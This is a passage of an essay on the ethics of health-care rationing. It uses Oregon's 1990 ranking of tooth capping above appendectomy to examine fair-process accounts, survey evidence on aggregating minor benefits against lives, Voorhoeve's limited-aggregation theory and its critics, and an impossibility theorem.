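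Cost-effectiveness analysis resolves all three problems. Under it, the sickest get no priority, the best outcome always takes precedence, and any aggregation is allowed if it produces more health per dollar. Daniels rejects this because it assumes that a benefit to one person always makes up for a loss to another. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971, had objected that this assumption ignores the "separateness of persons". Tooth capping and appendectomy raise all three problems at once. The appendicitis patients are the sickest, they are outnumbered, and a funding line just above appendectomy would leave them no chance of treatment under the programme.

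Like Eddy, Daniels thought that people's intuitions were much less developed for comparing one with many than for comparing one with one. He thought Kamm had given the problem useful structure, and found it plausible that some benefits are too minor to count against a life. But he doubted that her principles could answer many practical questions. The Oregon list supports his doubt, because the first treatment below the 1991 funding line was surgery for a slipped disc, a condition clearly worse than a sore throat and usually less bad than losing an arm. Even if relief from a slipped disc does count against a life, the principle doesn't determine how many patients would have to get that relief to outweigh one life.

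Daniels also suspected that Kamm's principles seemed better supported than they were because she had overlooked how much people disagree about her cases. Such disagreement is a serious difficulty for a public body, which has to justify its choices to people who do not share the principle, even though disagreement alone does not show that a principle is false.

### Fair process and Badano's objection

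Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, asked people directly how many outcomes of one kind they considered as valuable as a given number of another, which Oregon's survey had not done. Daniels thought this was the right question, but did not want the answers to make the decision. The numbers the interviewer started from swayed respondents, and different groups of Norwegians gave systematically different answers. Averaging those answers would override the disagreement. Counting preferences is a reasonable way to choose between chocolate and vanilla, but a majority can be wrong about what is fair, and people on the losing side deserve reasons.

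Daniels therefore turned to the process by which institutions decide. With James Sabin, he proposed four conditions, written at first for private health plans. The institution must publish its decisions and its reasons. Everyone affected must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited money. Patients must be able to appeal, and somebody must enforce the other conditions. The institution still considers cost-effectiveness, alongside other reasons. People may disagree about how much weight each reason deserves, but people who lose can at least see that the decision rested on reasons they recognise as relevant.

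Oregon's commission would have met some of these conditions better than others. It consulted the public, but its reasons for moving particular entries by hand are not always clear. Daniels wanted a record of reasons, like case law, so people could check whether later decisions were consistent with earlier ones.

The political philosopher Gabriele Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that these conditions leave too much open, because almost anything can be relevant to getting value for money, including cost-effectiveness itself. Daniels praised Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, as an example of fair process. Yet the institute considers factors such as severity of illness only when a treatment does poorly on cost-effectiveness. If Badano is right,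 a commission could publish Oregon's 1990 formula, explain its reasons, hear appeals and still rank tooth capping above appendectomy.

Badano also worries that without a rule for weighing relevant reasons that conflict, decision-makers fall back on intuition, which they cannot fully explain and which may hide outside pressure. In 2005, newspapers, patient groups and politicians pressed local health authorities in England to pay for the drug Herceptin for early breast cancer before regulators had assessed its safety for that use. One authority refused, then reversed its decision after the health secretary met its staff. Badano accepts that publishing reasons helps decision-makers resist such pressure, but thinks it does not help enough when the deciding reason is that a certain balance seemed right.

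As a remedy, Badano suggests a stricter condition, that decisions should rest on grounds every reasonable person could accept, not merely recognise as relevant. Since every decision leaves somebody without help, decision-makers would compare people two at a time and look for the choice that is least unacceptable to the person with most reason to object. Someone dying of appendicitis has a much stronger objection than any single person with a bad tooth, so the appendectomy comes first. Badano would still allow weaker claims to be added up when they are strong enough to be relevant, which brings back Kamm's problem of where to draw the line. The paper offers this as a direction for research, not a finished theory.

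Daniels's earlier work gives grounds for a reply. He allowed that the rationing problems might have solutions, but thought none was likely to win public acceptance in the foreseeable future. People disagree about how to weigh the claims of the sickest against the size of a benefit because their wider moral views differ, and institutions must make decisions in the meantime. The editorial *Accountability for reasonableness* notes that several countries had set up national commissions to write principles for setting priorities, and cites a criticism that the results were too general and unclear to use. Daniels's own theory of justice has the same limitation. It holds that society should protect health because health protects people's opportunities, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* explains, only a fair deliberative process can turn that principle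 into specific entitlements.

Badano's stricter condition also assumes part of what is in dispute. Singer and other defenders of adding up do not accept that fairness means comparing people two at a time, and Badano concedes that the general public is not committed to reasoning this way either. This matters little for tooth capping and appendectomy, because every commissioner rejected the order the formula produced, and few would have objected to a rule against letting minor benefits outweigh lives. It matters much more for treatments such as surgery for a slipped disc, where reasonable people disagree about whether the benefit should count against a life at all.

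## Surveys and theories since 1996

The rejection of the 1990 list does not show which feature of the formula was at fault. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, distinguishes two readings of the public outrage. On the usual reading, people think a health gain should count for somewhat more, up to a limit, when it goes to someone badly off. A Norwegian government committee proposed such a scheme, in which a QALY for someone with a large health burden could count three times as much as one for someone with a small burden. On the other reading, people think no number of minor harms outweighs a death, so no such weight is high enough.

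Giving extra weight to benefits for the badly off does not guarantee that an appendectomy ranks above a tooth cap. Tripling the value of the appendectomy's QALYs cuts its cost from $122 to about $41 per weighted QALY, well below the cap's $98. But if a cap cost $20 instead of $50, it would come to $39 per QALY and rank first again. Someone who wants only extra weight for the badly off should accept that result, but not someone who thinks capping teeth can never outweigh saving lives.

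### What the surveys found

In several surveys the median respondent gave the badly off finite extra weight, which seems to support the usual reading, but a large minority could disagree without changing the median. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser condition to equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. The lesser conditions included a cyst on the hand that occasionally causes mild pain and a benign brain tumour that causes frequent, often severe headaches but does not shorten life.

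Voorhoeve infers from the published data that 15 of the students, or 35.7 percent, named a number for the tumours but thought no number of cysts would be enough. Neither finite weights nor a rule that the worst off always come first can explain that pair of answers. The sample was tiny, and the question was about benefit rather than what one should do. A student could believe that curing a billion cysts does more good in total and still think it wrong to let ten people die for it, so the true share may be higher.

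Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas (1998) asked 83 Spanish students to choose between saving ten newborns and treating a very large number of other people, such as 100,000. Most preferred saving the newborns to relieving moderate pain. When the alternative was treating a severe condition with extreme pain, the median student would treat 225 people rather than save the newborns. We cannot tell from the published medians how many students gave both answers. Some who refused 100,000 might also have accepted ten million.

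Damschroder and colleagues (2007) surveyed a representative sample of 827 Americans. Forty percent would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than cure any number of people, in a population of a million, of paralysis in one foot. Only 7 percent said the same when the alternative was curing paraplegia. When the researchers extended the population to the whole world, 59 percent of these answers stayed the same. Voorhoeve applies that share to both groups, which gives 23.6 and 4.1 percent. He takes the difference, 19.5 percentage points, as the share of people who would let cases of paraplegia, but not foot paralysis, add up to outweigh quadriplegia. The share would probably be higher for minor harms, since a paralysed foot is much worse than a cyst. The survey did not ask about deaths, so it bears only indirectly on appendicitis.

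In a 2015 study, Cowell and colleagues asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether a large enough gain for one poor person would justify taking £1 from every rich person, however many there were. A third agreed but rejected absolute priority for the worst off. The study is even further from Oregon's problem, because losing £1 may not harm a rich person at all, whereas toothache is painful.

The survey closest to the Oregon case is the first of three experiments in Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation*. They asked Americans whether a hospital manager with money for one new operating room should use it to treat ten appendicitis patients every three months or a larger number of people with a milder condition. Participants could enter the number that would justify treating the larger group, or say that no number would. Ninety-four percent said no number of patients with cysts would justify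 it, and 82 percent said the same of patients with knee damage that causes an hour of pain a day and makes the knee give way. For brain tumours the figure was 68 percent.

Toothache is probably between the cyst and the damaged knee in severity, so most of these participants would presumably have rejected Oregon's order whatever the two treatments cost. But the results come from 77 people, after the researchers excluded 50 others who failed checks on attention or comprehension. Ticking "no number" is also easier than working one out. More than half the participants ticked it even when comparing knee damage with brain tumours, the two conditions they rated closest in severity, and 39 percent ticked it in all six comparisons. Some participants who ticked it may have meant only that the worse condition matters much more.

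The surveys strongly suggest that finite weights would not satisfy everyone. The size of the dissenting group is much less certain, because estimates range from a fifth to more than half and most respondents had never considered such questions before.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve's theory, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is an attempt to justify the dissenters' judgement. It is a version of limited aggregation with five parts:

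1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off that person is.
3. Two claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
4. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough when compared, one to one, with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and satisfies the largest total.

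The fourth part relies on the sacrifice test that Voorhoeve developed from Kamm's work. Someone with a painful brain tumour may put curing it ahead of saving a stranger's life, so that claim is relevant, but it would be indecently selfish to put treating a cyst first. Among claims that pass the test, each additional person counts as much as the one before.

The theory does not clearly put appendectomy above tooth capping. Voorhoeve (2020), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, tentatively suggests that nobody is obliged to give up more than a few months of healthy life to save a young stranger. On that view, a burden would be relevant if it deprived someone of more than about a third of a healthy year over a lifetime. At Oregon's California deduction of 0.170, toothache passes that threshold after two years. In the worked example it lasts five, so enough caps could outweigh an appendectomy.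 To avoid this result, a defender of the theory would have to set a higher threshold or point out that a dentist can end the pain sooner by pulling the tooth.

Kneer and Viehoff tested whether the sacrifice test explains people's judgments about adding up small harms. Of 138 participants, 66 percent said that no number of severed fingers could outweigh a life. If the test explained their answer, they should also think that a person must give up a finger to save a stranger from a burning building. Yet about 41 percent of them said that a rescuer is only required to suffer a lesser harm, as did about 60 percent of the participants who would let fingers add up. Voorhoeve predicts a difference in this direction, but the overall correlation was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge that these results cannot refute the test as a moral argument, since people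 may be wrong about what they owe to strangers.

### Do people misjudge large numbers?

Another possible explanation is that the dissenters' judgement is a mistake. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll, writing about reactions to genocide, suggested that people hardly feel the difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. Voorhoeve extends the idea to minor harms. If each further cure feels less important than the last, the felt value of curing cysts might level off below the value of ten lives, while the felt value of curing brain tumours levels off above it. The survey answers would then come from a failure to appreciate numbers, because the last person cured matters as much as the first and the total value should keep rising.

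This explanation requires a ceiling, which research on how people perceive numbers has not found. Young children place 3 halfway along a line from 0 to 10, as if each step were shorter than the last, but their scale seems roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm grows without limit. By the fourth grade, children place 3 correctly. Placing numbers on a line is also very different from valuing lives. The explanation may be right, but it is still a conjecture.

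### The cycle of choices

The two explanations predict different choices when there are three options. Someone whose sense of value merely levels off would not choose in a circle, but someone following Aggregate Relevant Claims could. Under that view, curing a thousand people of a moderate ailment can take priority over saving one life, and curing a million people of a minor ailment can take priority over curing the thousand. Yet saving the life takes priority over curing the million, because minor ailments are not relevant to a death.

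Defenders of full aggregation, the view that benefits of any size may add up, argue from the first two choices that if the million outweigh the thousand and the thousand outweigh the life, then the million must outweigh the life. In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord describe how people who deny this kind of inference can lose money. If they would pay a penny for each switch to an option they prefer, they can go round the circle of options and end up poorer where they started.

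Voorhoeve replies that what an option involves depends on the alternatives to it. Curing a million minor ailments disrespects a person who is left to die as a result, but not anyone whose moderate ailment is the only alternative. Once the descriptions of the options include this difference, the choices no longer form a circle. When all three options are available, the rule gives a definite answer, which is to cure the thousand.

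This answer is still odd, since the presence of a dying person changes the choice between the thousand and the million even though nobody saves that person. But it is not arbitrary, because the dying person could reasonably object to being passed over for minor ailments and would have less reason to object if the ailments were serious.

### Mixed groups and shared budgets

The philosopher Patrick Tomlin accepts that reply in *On Limited Aggregation*, but argues that the theory fails when people in the same group have different needs. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and mild impairments are not relevant to death. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. If the strongest claim in the whole case determines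 which claims count, the 100 mild claims no longer do. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn round and save the ten. Adding a dying person to the larger group has made that group less worth saving.

Comparing each claim only with those on the other side avoids this result but produces another. Suppose the ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person, and then one mild impairment is added to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single mild claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion do not because they compete with a death. One person's mild impairment can therefore tip the decision against ten severe impairments and a billion mild ones. Tomlin had accepted this form of limited aggregation but gave it up because of these cases.

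The philosopher Victor Tadros proposed a repair that compares claims in stages. The strongest claims first cancel out against others relevant to them, and weaker claims may then decide between whatever remains. But this allows a headache to break a tie between two lives, contrary to Kamm's principle of irrelevant utility. Kneer and Viehoff put a similar case to 109 people. A rescuer has one dose of antidote for two snakebite victims and could also cure a mild headache by going to one of them. Fifty-five percent of those given this version thought the rescuer should flip a coin, which conflicts with Tadros's repair. When the extra benefit was preventing a weekly headache for life, only 22 percent chose the coin and 67 percent chose the larger benefit.

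Tomlin also doubts that a health budget involves competing claims in Voorhoeve's sense. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, two patients need operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can pay for either operation and any one person's pill, so no two claims exclude each other. Oregon likewise could pay for any given cap and any given appendectomy, but not for everything.

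One way to extend the rule is to ignore every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the budget. But suppose the hospital can save a dying patient very cheaply. Even after the patient is saved, that claim would still rule out cheap treatments for mild impairment, so the hospital would have to spend the rest of its budget on extremely expensive treatments for severe impairment. Tomlin instead considers going through the claims one at a time, asking what else the money for each could do. This avoids the absurd result, but it is unclear whether a hospital that has refused a dying patient may then spend any remaining money on mild complaints.

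### The case for full aggregation

Full aggregation avoids the problems with mixed groups and can be applied directly to a budget. It also gives every unit of benefit a fixed value, however many other people benefit. But it requires accepting that preventing enough headaches outweighs saving a life. Its defenders can argue that every alternative has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Ord argue this way about QALYs, though their concern is disability discrimination, the federal government's objection to Oregon's plan in 1992, rather than small benefits.

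Beckstead and Ord describe a clinic that can treat only one of two 20-year-olds. If treated, Alice would live for 45 years but be blind. Beth could have either 60 years of life with blindness or 35 in full health, and she prefers the 35. Beth's 60 years are a larger benefit than Alice's 45, but choosing Beth's 35 healthy years over Alice's 45 would count Alice's blindness against her. A health service must therefore sometimes favour a smaller benefit, override a patient's choice for no gain, discriminate against disability, or rank the three options in a circle. Beckstead and Ord conclude that discrimination alone is not a clear reason to abandon QALYs.

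Davies, in *Bursting Bubbles?*, replies that QALYs can also produce a circle if doctors respect patients' reasonable preferences. Chris could live for 60 years with blindness, while Don could have either 55 years with blindness or 35 in full health. If a year with blindness scores 0.5, these options are worth 30, 27.5 and 35 QALYs respectively. The scores rank Don's healthy years first, Chris's treatment second and Don's longer life third. But if Don prefers the longer life, respecting his preference ranks it above his healthy years, which completes the circle. A service that considers only QALYs avoids the circle by overriding Don's preference. Neither argument proves that small benefits can outweigh a life, but Beckstead and Ord show that one unwelcome implication is not enough to reject a method.

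### An impossibility result

In 2010 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved that no consistent ranking of outcomes can satisfy five modest-looking conditions. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, sets them out in a paper revised in 2025:

- A large gain for one very badly off person justifies a small loss for each of any number of well-off people.
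- Large enough gains for everyone else justify a small loss for one person.
- A change that benefits everyone is an improvement.
- Moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total or leaving the giver below the recipient, does not make things worse.
- The ranking of two outcomes stays the same if the whole population is copied any number of times.

Sakamoto shows that a conflict arises even without the last two conditions if large gains for some fixed number of people, say 1,000, always justify a small loss for one. In a version of the proof with invented numbers, six people are badly off and 18,000 are comfortable. Each of the six in turn gains 10 units of well-being, and every comfortable person loses 1 unit each time. Then one of the six loses 4 units so that 1,000 comfortable people can gain 5 units each. This happens three times to each of the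 six, with a new thousand every time. Each of the six has gained 10 units and lost 12, and each comfortable person has lost 6 and gained 5. Everyone is worse off, although every step followed one of the two principles.

Sakamoto's way out is to require large gains for a sufficient share of the population instead of a fixed number of people, and to drop the condition about copying. One ranking that then works is:

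**Score = λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × average well-being**

Here uᵢ is a person's well-being, θ is a poverty threshold, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the population. If someone dying of appendicitis counts as below the threshold, saving them raises the first term by their full gain in well-being, up to the threshold. Curing everyone's toothache raises the average by only the benefit of curing one toothache, however large the population. With a suitable λ, no number of cured toothaches can outweigh saving the life, but large gains for much of the population still can.

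The drawback is that each person's minor benefit counts for less in a larger population, so a choice that is right for Oregon could be wrong for a country made up of ten identical Oregons. That is hard to justify if everyone's health matters equally. Sakamoto also concedes that the formula can favour great sacrifices. With λ at 0.2 and the threshold at 0, it implies that having one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 is better than having that person at 0 and everyone else at 100. Limiting the value of high well-being would prevent this, but would make further gains for people already well off almost worthless.

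Fleurbaey and Tungodden's own example of a rule that avoids the theorem gives people less weight the higher they rank in well-being. If the weight falls by about 1 percent with each rank, nearly everyone in a population of 100 million has almost no weight. Aggregate Relevant Claims avoids the theorem in another way, by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on which alternatives are available.

### Minor care in practice

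Broome's objection about hospital painkillers applies to any theory that rules out weighing minor ailments against lives, and he says he has never heard anyone object to hospitals providing them. Voorhoeve replies that treating minor pain can help patients recover and make taxpayers more willing to fund the health service. Some minor ailments also become serious. Fungal toenail infections occasionally lead to dangerous infections, and treating everyone may be cheaper than finding the few at risk. The same reasoning would apply to damaged teeth if enough of them led to serious illness. However, the reply covers only part of what health services do, because much minor care does not prevent anything more serious.

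In 2006 the Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care proposed a stricter policy. The state would pay nothing for conditions with an annual burden below 0.1 of a healthy year per person, such as fungal toenails. For other conditions, the most it would pay per healthy year gained would be €80,000 multiplied by the condition's annual burden. The limit would be €80,000 per healthy year for preventing a death and €24,000 for treating paraplegia, which has a burden of 0.3. At these rates, curing 12 young people of paraplegia would take priority over saving one young person's life. On Oregon's scale, toothache would pass the threshold, with a limit of €13,600.

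Voorhoeve supports the general form of the plan but not its annual threshold. A condition with a burden of 0.09 would receive nothing, although a person who has it for 60 years loses the equivalent of 5.4 healthy years. A threshold based on lifetime burden would avoid this.

The Dutch government at first rejected the plan, apparently because it did not want cost-effectiveness to be central to decisions about life and death. The coalition agreement of 2012 endorsed both parts in outline, but according to Voorhoeve's 2018 article, the government had still not implemented the exclusion of minor ailments. The policy proposals exempted treatments that save money in the long run, that prevent larger harms, or that would be too much trouble to exclude.
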